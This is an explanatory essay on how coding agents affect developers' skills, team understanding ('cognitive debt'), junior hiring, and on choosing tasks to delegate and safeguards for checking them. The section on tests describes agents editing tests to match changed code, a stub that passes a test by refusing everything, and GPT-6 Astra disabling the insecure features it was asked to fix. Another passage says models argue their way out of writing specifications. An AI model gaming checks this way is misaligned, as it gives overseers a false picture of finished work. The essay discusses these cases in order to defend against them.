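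*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Engineers worried that using Claude too much could weaken the coding skills they need to use it well, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One person worried less about being able to code alone than about being able to use AI safely on important work.

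Several engineers described things they used to learn by accident and no longer do. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to it, and learns from them how the whole system fits together. With Claude, they go straight to the fault and skip that reading. Another engineer used to go through every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now had to ask AI.

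A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior might suggest, and that only someone with experience would have seen the danger. A senior engineer felt safe using Claude because years of writing code by hand had taught them what a good answer looked like, but would have worried more early in their career.

These opinions come from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and nobody tested their skills. Their answers weren't anonymous, so they may have had reason to play down problems, which makes the worries they did report more credible. The most capable models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so they probably delegate much more today.

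### Whether reviewing and designing are enough practice

mpt.solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) is a reply that accepts Faye's worry about skills and disputes the remedy. It compares the developer to a senior engineer who reviews a junior's work without retyping it. On this view, senior engineers stay sharp by reviewing critically and go rusty when they stop. The reply cites the Trio experiment as evidence, since people who asked for explanations scored at least 65% with the same tool that left others below 40%.

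The experiment supports this only in part. Seven of the 12 high scorers wrote the code themselves, as Faye would recommend. The other five had the assistant write code and then studied it, which is closer to reviewing. The narrow gap on reading questions and the wide one on debugging also suggest that people mostly improve at what they practise. Reading an agent's code may keep a developer good at reading code but help less with debugging.

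mpt.solutions also recommends moving supervision out of people's heads and into tests and automatic rules, which don't tire or forget. The shop could have a test that starts two servers and checks that they share one count, and the test would catch the faulty limiter even if the whole team had forgotten why it mattered. But someone has to think of the test first, and that takes the same knowledge as spotting the fault in review. Tests preserve what a developer already knows, and they are less help with a kind of fault that nobody on the team has met.

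Designing with agents offers a different kind of practice. A developer who chooses how to divide a program still predicts how well that division will work, and learns the prediction was wrong when later changes become difficult. One Hacker News commenter argued that a junior who builds an unmanageable program with agents will learn from it, much as earlier beginners learned from messes they wrote by hand. Agents may speed up this learning, because a developer can try three designs in the time it used to take to build one. Another commenter objected that employers won't allow time for the lesson and will just ask for the model to fix the mess. Agents can also keep extending a poor design for several steps, as they did in *SlopCodeBench*, so its problems can appear late, when they are harder to trace to the decision that caused them.

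### Skills that may no longer be needed

Losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Programmers once wrote instructions for particular processors and managed a computer's memory by hand. Most stopped when programming languages took over those jobs, and few of them regret it. Some of Anthropic's engineers see agents as the next such step. One admitted to losing skills "for sure" but no longer needed them and expected to recover them if necessary. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it makes sense only if programming will one day return to how it was.

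The comparison with programming languages is convincing for some skills. A developer who forgets the exact name of a function loses little, since a model can supply it. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems. The comparison is weaker for debugging and judging a design. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, is reliable enough that programmers almost never check its output. By contrast, more than half of the Anthropic employees in the survey said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. The share of work they can delegate must have grown with later models, but as long as people have to check an agent's work, they need some way of telling when it is wrong.

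Better agents will reduce the number of mistakes that people have to catch, but the remaining ones may be harder to see. If agents stop making obvious errors but still occasionally propose something clever and dangerous, expert reviewers will still be useful, but those with basic skills will have little to contribute. Anthropic's staff also pointed out that, because of the earlier shift, most engineers no longer understand how their programs use memory. The industry could manage without most engineers knowing this because a few specialists still do.

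### What is known about experienced developers

Many experienced developers say that AI has taught them things. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Respondents also reported learning new skills and writing down, for agents to use, knowledge they had previously kept in their heads. On Hacker News, a programmer with 35 years' experience claimed to have learned more about languages and tools in a few years of working with agents than in all the years before. Another commenter asked whether people who said this had tried using their new knowledge without the model.

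Doing new work with AI doesn't mean having learned to do it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background who used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with AI but lost that ability when they lost access, and the researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. Respondents to the Microsoft survey were asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. That question invites examples of gains, and the answers can't show whether people learned new skills or could only do the work with AI.

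Some older evidence about working without AI comes from Italy, where ChatGPT became unavailable for about a month in spring 2023 after a decision by the country's data protection authority. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 GitHub users during the ban. It reports that less experienced developers worked faster and wrote better code without the chatbot, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The slowdown doesn't show that experienced developers had lost any skill, since ChatGPT had existed for only four months and anyone who loses a useful tool can expect to take longer. The results for less experienced developers suggest that they had been relying on bad answers, which current models would give less often.

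In a more recent anecdote, a developer with over 25 years' experience had used a model to write a dozen connections to outside services. When called into a meeting without warning, the developer couldn't answer basic questions about them and felt more embarrassed than in any previous meeting. The developer could presumably still write such code but had never learned how this code worked, which is a problem for the team as much as for the individual.

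None of these studies tested experienced developers without AI before and after a long period of delegation, so the claim that agents erode existing skills is plausible but unproven. Such a test is becoming harder to run, as METR found when it had trouble recruiting for its second experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter instructions, and the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

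## What the team knows and whom it trains

A team can own code that works, passes its tests and reads well, even though none of its members can explain the design. Since late 2025, many developers have called this lack of understanding cognitive debt. In experiments, people knew less about code they hadn't written, but researchers haven't measured how much this slows repairs in working teams. Agents also take over the small jobs from which new developers used to learn a system. Employment of young developers in the United States has fallen since 2022, and AI is probably only one of the causes.

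### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, which he called a "theory", and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part does for users and why it is built that way, and can see how a new request resembles something the program already does. At the online shop, such a person knows that the limit on password resets protects customers' inboxes, and that the limit is checked before the account lookup to hide who shops there.

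Naur's main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the first group, but still proposed several major additions that ignored what the existing structure could do and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but patches had made it ineffective.

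Another example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, starting when it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. The death becomes visible when nobody can intelligently make a requested change. In Naur's view, a new team can't rebuild the theory from documents alone and would usually do better to throw the code away and solve the problem again.

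Two cases can't establish that such a revival is impossible, and Naur also described it as merely costly and unreliable. But the compiler story supports the weaker claim that good programmers with good documents can still fail to see which changes fit a design.

### A fault at two in the morning

Suppose an agent wrote the shop's reset limiter, and the developer who approved it read only the description and the test results. The limiter stores a count in the shared database for every address anyone enters, even if it belongs to no customer. One night somebody sends requests for millions of invented addresses. The counts fill the database, customers can no longer log in or pay, and an alarm wakes the developer on duty.

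The developer has never seen this code and asks an agent for help. Within minutes the agent finds the overgrown table and proposes storing counts only for addresses that belong to customers. The two-line change passes every test, and the shop works again. But the "too many requests" warning now appears only for real customers, so outsiders can once more use it to find out who shops there. A developer who had helped decide the order of the checks would probably have rejected the proposal, deleted the expired counts and blocked the computers sending the requests.

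In this example, the missing knowledge hardly delays the repair but makes it worse. In other cases it could cause a long delay. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews practitioners' accounts from 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources. One of them contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. These times are one writer's illustration, and the review doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

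### Cognitive debt and technical debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 for code that a team releases quickly but that creates more work later. In a study of 54 people writing essays, Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" for the lower mental engagement of those who used ChatGPT. The related software term "comprehension debt" came into use in 2025. Wheeler's *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) credits it to an article by Gorman, among others. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines it as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands.

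Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, did the most to spread the term "cognitive debt" among developers. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, dates Storey's first use of the term to October 2025. On 9 February, Storey (2026) published a blog post about cognitive debt, describing the term as already gaining traction. Willison recommended the post six days later. The collection by Tavantzis and colleagues has more sources from March than from any other month.

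Storey's post describes a student team building a product for a course. After seven or eight weeks, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey didn't test the two explanations separately, so the students may also have been right about the code.

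Technical debt is a property of the code, while cognitive debt concerns what people know about it. If an agent wrote the simple version of the shop's staff check and nobody knows why staff may have 20 resets an hour, the team has little technical debt but some cognitive debt. If a developer wrote the nested version last week and remembers every branch, the team has some technical debt but little cognitive debt. An agent can tidy the nested version in a minute, but it can't give the team the missing knowledge by editing the code.

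No single developer has to understand everything. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats cognitive debt as a property of the team, which needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely. Storey distinguishes it from "intent debt", which arises when nobody has written down the goals and reasons behind a system. Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt relative to the work ahead, so a script its owner will delete tomorrow creates almost none, even if the owner doesn't understand it.

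### Code from departed colleagues

Ginac (2026) argues in *Epistemological Debt* that no person may ever have had a theory of generated code, which makes it different from the code developers have always inherited from colleagues who left. Somebody once understood that inherited code, and the team can often still reach them. Even if it can't, the author's choices may follow a pattern that a patient reader can work out.

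The difference is smaller if the team keeps good records. The transcript of an agent's session can include the developer's instructions, the plans the agent considered and the test results, which is more than most departing colleagues leave. If the team discards the transcript, a later session starts with only the code and any existing documents.

Ginac also describes how developers who understand a system can be misled by that knowledge after agents change the code. In an invented example, an engineer designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, including a check that stops the same payment from going through twice. Over six months, agents rework the surrounding code, and the engineer approves each change. When customers report duplicate charges, the engineer goes straight to the check and finds it working. The fault is in one of the approved changes, which gave every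 retry a new identifying key, so the check treated each retry as a new payment. Ginac has proposed a study to find out whether this happens in practice, but has not run it.

Naur's advice to start again takes much less work to follow now that an agent can rewrite a feature in an hour. Ginac considers such a rewrite useless for restoring knowledge, because the team gets new code without working out the solution. Storey lists reimplementation, with different tests or design elements, as a possible way for the team to rebuild its understanding. Both could be right, since the effect may depend on whether people make the design choices or only approve the result.

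### Whether a model's explanation is enough

A model can read the limiter and describe what it does, often better than a tired colleague could, but the reasons behind it are harder to recover. A current model might well identify why the check comes before the account lookup, because hiding who has an account is a standard precaution. But if the limit is five because the shop's email provider threatened in a phone call to cut the shop off, and nobody wrote this down, no model can find that reason in the code. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that a model may then invent a plausible reason, which is worse than answering that the reason is unknown.

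Explanations also help only if people learn from them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who asked for explanations did well on the quiz. But in the website experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six agent users who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on questions about it, while the nine who told the agent which code elements to use averaged 74%. The groups were small and overlapped, and people may have asked for explanations because they were already confused. Storey worries that a team that generates its documentation will appear to understand its system, which would make gaps in its understanding harder to notice.

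Some teams have agents fix code that people can't understand. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving the agent any bug in such code, then running the existing tests on its fix. This can work as long as the agent finds the fault and the tests would reveal a bad fix, but at the shop no test covered the leak.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for running large computer networks in which agents resolved well-understood incidents about a hundred times as fast as the human-driven process. The agents followed written playbooks that recorded what only senior engineers had known before. This is good evidence that teams can preserve part of their knowledge for agents to use. But somebody had to understand each type of failure before anyone could write its playbook, and engineers still handled the new types.

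In a survey reported in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% of respondents wanted an agent to help them get oriented during an incident, for example by finding the affected services and the recent changes that might be responsible. They wanted people to keep control of changes to the live system, and one doubted that an agent would have enough "background/historical context" to decide correctly.

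### What researchers have measured

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to testing the situation of the developer on call at night. Its 35 participants searched for planted errors both in code they had written by hand or produced by chatting with a model and in a method they had never seen.

| | Written by hand | Produced with chat | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
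| Average time on the task | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct finds credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People who had produced code with a chatbot still knew it much better than a stranger's code. The unseen method contained five errors instead of four, which accounts for some, but not most, of the extra time. Each method was short, and participants searched for errors soon after writing the code. In a large system, months later, memory would help less and the differences between the three columns might be smaller.

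Participants weren't always aware of the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave their handwritten and chat-generated code the same score. Ten said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, which found no major difference in understanding between people who used AI and those who did not. Within the AI group, people who let the model lead struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere. None of these experiments measured whether professional developers could explain code that their own team had merged weeks earlier, which would be the most direct test of cognitive debt.

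Evidence on repair times comes mainly from companies with something to sell. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) analysed more than 28 million automated runs of its testing and delivery service, and reports that most teams are struggling to recover from failures fast enough to keep pace. Wheeler reports that Faros, which sells engineering analytics, found that incidents per pull request had tripled. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a Coleman Parkes survey commissioned by Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of faults. The survey found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code.

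Even accurate repair times wouldn't show that missing knowledge caused a delay, because a repair also takes longer if the team notices the fault late, the code is complicated or several faults arrive at once. Ginac suggests comparing similar organizations and timing only the diagnosis, from when the team notices a fault to when it knows the cause. If cognitive debt is the problem, organizations that use AI heavily should take longer to diagnose faults, and their developers' scores on tests of understanding should account for the difference.

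The usual measure of how widely a team shares its knowledge is the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before a project got into serious trouble. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes the standard way to estimate it. A program uses the project's history to identify the experts on each file, then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever is an expert on the most files, until more than half the files have no expert. If one developer is the only expert on 40 of 100 files and another is the only expert on 20 others, removing both leaves 60 files without an expert, so the truck factor is two.

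Knowledge was often concentrated in a few people before agents existed. In 2016 Avelino and colleagues estimated a truck factor of two or less for about two-thirds of 133 popular projects. It is harder to tell whether agents have made this worse, because the estimate assumes that people understand the code recorded under their names. Wheeler argues that agents have made the measure meaningless, since the history looks the same whether a developer studied a module carefully before merging it or never read a line. That probably goes too far, because people who merge a lot of code in one area may still know it better than others do. But nobody knows how reliable the estimate still is, and a high truck factor no longer gives a team much assurance. Wheeler would test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how the system will behave or where a change belongs, but no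 such test exists yet for a whole team and system.

### Small tasks and new developers

Naur thought that newcomers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it, as a music student learns from a teacher. Adding the shop's reset limit, which takes about thirty lines, would be a typical first job. The newcomer has to find the login limiter, learn that the shop runs on four servers, and hear from a reviewer why the check comes first. A team could now give the same job to an agent in one sentence.

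In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay based partly on developers' online discussions, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) counts junior developers' work among the easiest to hand over to agents. The essay quotes a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who felt like "a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions on to the agent. In a conference talk, *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) warns that this could leave the industry short of people able to supervise agents later.

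Ginac points out that earlier automation left time for training, because the first operators of an automated plant had run it by hand and could teach their successors. With coding agents, experienced developers may stop working out changes themselves at the same time as newcomers do, so newcomers see less of the reasoning they are supposed to learn. A firm also has little incentive to prevent this, because it pays for a junior's slow first year and a competitor may hire the trained developer in the third year.

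Agents could also help juniors by letting them attempt larger jobs. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with weaker web-programming skills did about as well as stronger ones on the first website task when they had an agent, but worse when they had the restricted chatbot. A junior who would once have spent a month on small fixes might now build a whole feature and learn how its parts fit together. But the weaker students understood less of the code they submitted, so the size of a job doesn't reliably show how much someone learned from it.

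Juniors can also ask an agent questions that they would be embarrassed to ask a busy colleague. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) summarizes a study of 621 diaries by 207 students working on software projects. Some students accepted code they didn't understand, while others used AI to help them understand it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student whose generated code worked at first, but who could hardly follow its syntax when it needed changing. The diaries don't show which habit leads to better developers. When juniors take their questions to an agent, senior colleagues don't hear them and may not find out what the juniors have misunderstood.

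### Junior hiring

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

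AI can't have caused all of that fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs that November, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company that stops growing usually cuts hiring first, which mostly affects people at the start of their careers.

To separate these causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in different occupations at the same firm. Suppose a firm employs 20% fewer young developers than before, and 10% fewer young people in jobs that AI can hardly do. The 10% fall is roughly how much the firm has shrunk for other reasons, so the fall specific to developers is about 11% (0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89). The study covered all occupations and found a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in those most exposed to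 AI. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms or computer occupations, so a correction in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

For developers, the question is still open. If firms had over-hired junior programmers but not junior staff in other jobs, the later correction would look like an effect of AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in American résumés and job advertisements. Compared with firms that didn't adopt generative AI, junior employment fell at firms that did, mainly because they hired fewer people. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and some may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

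AI has probably reduced junior hiring, but the size of its effect on programmers is uncertain. Both studies mostly cover the years of autocomplete and chat, so they can't show how agents have affected hiring since. Chen and Stratton's more recent data on firms with agents show no significant change in total employment, but that total could hide a fall in junior jobs.

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. AI and the loss of entry-level jobs may have discouraged students, but enrolment counts don't record their reasons. Most students who started a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, so companies that want to train more juniors then will have fewer graduates to choose from.

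## Deciding what to delegate and how to check it

A task suits a coding agent if there is a check the agent can't easily pass without doing the work, the code won't last long, a mistake would do little damage, and the developer could judge the result. Few tasks meet all four conditions. Teams delegate many others anyway and rely on safeguards such as specifications, tests and code review. All of these safeguards can fail, and most of the evidence for them comes from practitioners' accounts.

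### What makes a task suitable

An agent keeps trying until its result passes whatever check it has, so a poor check can let the wrong result through. Suppose the online shop wants its pages to load faster and gives an agent a timer. The agent could get a faster time by removing the product photos. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, warns that an agent told to shorten a program's start-up time will ignore anything that isn't measured, including whether the program still works correctly. A test that every product page still has its photo would prevent this shortcut but not others.

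Code that won't last long needs less care. A script that converts last year's orders to a new file format runs once, so it doesn't matter if the code is untidy or nobody understands it next year. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani also considers how many people have to understand the code. A lone developer with no users can rely mostly on tests, while a team that will maintain a system for years also needs reviews to spread knowledge of it. Osmani thinks the danger comes when a prototype gains users, because its developers tend to keep their old habits for a few months too long.

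How much damage a mistake can do depends on what the code controls and whether the team can undo the mistake. A shop can correct a wrong price in a minute, but it can't undo a leak that tells outsiders who its customers are.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined developers' ability to judge the result, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in that task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. It also checked for evidence of success, such as passing tests or commits. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjustment for the kind and estimated value of the work. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with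 no code written 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5–7% of the time.

People outside software jobs reached verified success almost as often as people in them (26% compared with 30%). Knowing what a correct result looks like therefore seems to matter more than being able to write the code. But Anthropic used models to rate both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't observe what happened to the code afterwards.

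### A rewrite and a redesign

Sumner could delegate the rewrite of Bun to agents because the program already had unusually thorough tests. According to Willison (2026), Sumner moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust mainly to eliminate memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. They contained about a million assertions, each comparing an actual result with the expected one. When the agents made mistakes, Sumner changed the instructions and process that had produced the code instead of correcting it by hand.

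Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reported in July that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, whose model did the rewrite, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. The job did not meet two of the four conditions, because Bun will be in use for years and many people depend on it, so the tests had to make up for both. With less thorough tests, the agents could have changed behaviour that users relied on without anyone noticing.

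Suppose the shop's owner asks the team to "get the shop ready for business customers". The team could treat a business as an ordinary customer with a discount, or create company accounts that several employees share, each with their own login. The choice affects invoices, password resets and who can see which orders, and the team may not find out for a year that it chose badly. Both designs could pass every existing test, and no test can determine which is better, because that depends on what businesses will want from the shop. An agent given only the owner's sentence would have to pick one design and build it.

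Zechner recommends writing a system's architecture and interfaces by hand, or at least working on them closely with an agent, because developers find out what they want to build as the code takes shape. He also argues that an agent sees only part of a large codebase and misses more of the relevant code as the codebase grows, so it duplicates what already exists. He is drawing on his own experience and offers no measurements. The shop's team could still delegate a quick, disposable prototype of each design to an agent, then show the prototypes to a few businesses before choosing.

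### A cost comparison

The hours in this example are invented. They compare one change written with assistance and the same change delegated to an agent.

| Invented hours | Assisted | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | – | 0.5 |
| Writing | 4.0 | – |
| Reviewing | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected rework | – | 0.9 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The delegated change has a 30% chance of needing three more hours of rework, which adds an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 hours. Delegation still saves 2.1 hours on average. Even with the rework, the delegated change takes 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 hours, the same as the assisted one, so delegating the first change takes no longer than assisted coding.

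If unfamiliarity with the code adds half an hour to each later change, the 2.1 hours saved by delegating last for 4.2 changes, and by the fifth the team has lost time overall. This half-hour is the least certain number in the example. If the delay is only six minutes, the saving lasts for 21 changes, and if it is an hour, for two. Borg and colleagues found no clear slowdown when people extended code written with AI assistance, but they didn't test code that an agent had written unattended. The delay would be smaller if somebody new made the later changes, since that person wouldn't know the code in either case.

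The table leaves out faults that reach users. If delegation adds a 2% chance of an outage that takes up 100 working hours, the expected loss is two hours, nearly all of the time saved. The table also gives everyone's time equal weight, although delegation doubles the reviewing, and reviewers were already the bottleneck in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

A team that uses the saved time to write more code will have more code to maintain. The developer James Shore, whom Willison quotes, calculates that if a team doubles its output and each piece of code costs twice as much to maintain, its maintenance costs will quadruple. If each piece costs the same to maintain as before, the total still doubles. Shore's calculation assumes the team keeps everything it writes, so it doesn't apply to disposable scripts.

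### Safeguards before the agent starts

Willison quotes a passage in which Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how the Claude Code team reviews code. They ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automatic, would catch it.

A written specification catches wrong guesses about what the developer wants, such as the agent's guess about where to count the shop's password resets. *Agentic Code Review* describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans for 20 to 30 agents and finds that the quality of a plan determines how long they can work unattended. But the code also goes through an automatic check before each merge, so it is hard to tell how much the plans contribute.

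Faye objects to relying on a specification because it can't include a problem that nobody foresaw. Osmani has a model draft the specification and approves it before any coding starts, but a developer who approves too quickly turns the model's guesses into requirements. Agents may also skip the specification. According to Osmani's *Agent Skills*, models readily produce a plausible argument that a particular task doesn't need one, so Osmani puts rebuttals in their instructions.

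Tests catch code that doesn't meet the specification, provided the agent can't change them. Otherwise it may alter what the code does and then edit the test to match. Osmani therefore advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. When Willison and Alex Garcia repaired security faults in Datasette, Willison's program for publishing data, one usually created the tests that exposed a fault and the other created the fix. Willison found this extremely productive, and it meant two people had looked at each problem. Pan and colleagues also provide indirect experimental support, having traced most of the harm to later changes to code that already failed earlier tests.

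An agent can still pass a fixed test without doing the task. Here is an extreme example for the shop's limit of five resets an hour:

```python
def may_send(address):
    return False

def test_sixth_request_is_refused():
    for _ in range(5):
        may_send("ana@example.com")
    assert not may_send("ana@example.com")
```

The test passes, but the shop no longer sends any reset emails. A second test, checking that the first five requests succeed, would expose the problem. Something similar happened at Spawn when GPT-6 Astra switched off the insecure features it was supposed to fix. A scan for insecure features would presumably have found none. Astra had marked the features to be turned on again after the fixes, so it may have left the job unfinished rather than misunderstood it, but a security check alone wouldn't show which. A team can make such results less likely by also testing what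 must keep working and by hiding some tests from the agent.

Faults are easier to find and undo in small changes. Osmani cites *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a January 2026 study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests, in which about 28% merged almost instantly. Agents did well on small, well-defined changes but tended to abandon a pull request once a reviewer gave subjective feedback. This doesn't prove that dividing a large job makes it safer, because jobs that are small to begin with are usually easier. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time can also approve every piece without noticing that the overall design is bad. Zechner points out that small, harmless mistakes accumulate much faster with agents, because a person can write only so much code in a day. He recommends limiting the code generated each day to what the developer can review.

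Restricted permissions limit the damage from mistakes that other safeguards miss. If an agent clearing out the shop's overgrown table of reset counts has full access to the live database, it could delete customer records too. If it has only a copy, the same mistake would leave the live data intact. Teams can also block particular actions automatically. mpt.solutions recommends hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in an agent's work, because an agent can overlook a written instruction but can't skip a hook. Geoffrey Huntley, another developer whom Willison quotes, wrote a hook that rejects any commit that bypasses Huntley's diagnostics library and returns an instruction to use the library. Huntley reports that the agent now gets this right every time.

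That is one developer's report about one rule. A hook that searches for certain words can miss code that does the same thing without those words. Permissions have to let the agent do its job, so an agent allowed to edit the login code can still break it.

### Checks on the finished change

A person reading the code can notice problems that nobody thought to specify. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes using an agent to add support for the code-hosting service GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac application that displays the status of automated builds. Only some requests to GitLab need an access token, but the agent wrote functions that always required one. When later code had no token to pass, the program wouldn't compile. The agent responded by passing an empty piece of text instead, wherever the program called one of these functions.

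The tool's fix worked, but it used an empty string to mean "no token". The right fix was to mark the value as optional, which in Swift takes a single question mark in the function's declaration. Doernenburg saw this because he knew the language and the design. A test of the feature would have passed either way. He was using Windsurf with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2025. He later found Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 better, though still not good enough to leave unsupervised. He calls his account an anecdote.

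Reading code fails as a check when there is too much to read or the reader is in a hurry. According to *Agentic Code Review*, the analytics company Faros found that merges without any review rose 31% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport quotes a senior engineer whose agent-written features had twice crashed the company's product. The engineer found careful review "easy to just blow off" under pressure to work faster, and now writes most code by hand.

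Developers who read AI-written code carefully may still not understand it for long. One commenter on Newport's essay spent several days reviewing a fix that Claude Fable had written, and the fix passed a strict review by colleagues. A week later, the commenter could barely explain it to a manager.

AI reviewers can extend the coverage. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer, although a person still has to approve each change. This figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Osmani also cites an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They commented on 617 places in total, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one reviewer. Using different reviewers may therefore catch more faults, but some of the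 comments must have been false alarms. Osmani suggests matching the effort to the risk. Under this approach, a settings change gets an automatic check and a glance, while code that handles payments gets two AI reviewers, a security check and a human reviewer who owns the system.

Measuring code after the merge catches faults that appear only in use. Spawn's founder, quoted by Willison, says the company can reverse a broken change in 30 seconds and breaks things on purpose to test its recovery. About 60% of the company's work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. But a fault that produces no error can go unnoticed for months, and reversing a change won't undo a leak of customers' data. A model policy from Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for research software, has contributors name the AI tool and model in each commit. These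 labels would also let a team compare agents' changes with people's.

### What projects and developers allow

The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, refuse agents' code but accept their help in finding bugs. They welcome agents' bug reports that include a test case reproducing the fault, according to the project's *AGENTS.md*, a file of guidance for coding agents. Contributors can attach a patch to demonstrate a possible fix, and the developers will review a concise, well-written pull request as a proof of concept before writing the change themselves. Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, notes that the project added the file in May 2026 and soon removed the word "currently" from its statement refusing agents' code.

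The file doesn't explain the refusal. The project already required outside contributors to put their work in the public domain and usually to supply legal paperwork, so the refusal probably lost it few contributions. Treating bug reports differently from code is sensible, because the developers can check a report by running its test but would have to maintain the code for years. The reports still take time to sort, though, and so many arrived that the project moved them to a separate forum.

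Meltano's *Agentic Coding* sets a more open policy for the company's data-transfer software. Contributors may use agents if they personally review, understand and test the result, and the maintainers close pull requests that appear to break this rule. The maintainers can rerun the tests, but they can't easily tell whether a contributor understood the code. Scientific Python offers a stricter policy for projects with few reviewers. Under it, projects reject unsolicited AI-generated pull requests, bar autonomous agents and tell contributors to discuss a change before submitting it.

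Under Willison's rule, agents can write any amount of code as long as the developer can confidently verify each change. Riskier changes need more checking, and Willison and Garcia spent almost a week writing and reviewing Datasette's security fixes together. At a minimum, developers should never assume that generated code works until it has been executed (Willison, 2026).

Doernenburg also uses Claude Code regularly but pays more attention to the structure of the code. He divides a feature into parts, reads the agent's output and rejects needless complexity, such as a proposed cache that the agent couldn't justify. When agents repeatedly misread how GitLab supplies users' pictures, he wrote that part himself. This takes more reading than Willison's rule on ordinary changes, but it can catch problems that don't affect whether a program works.

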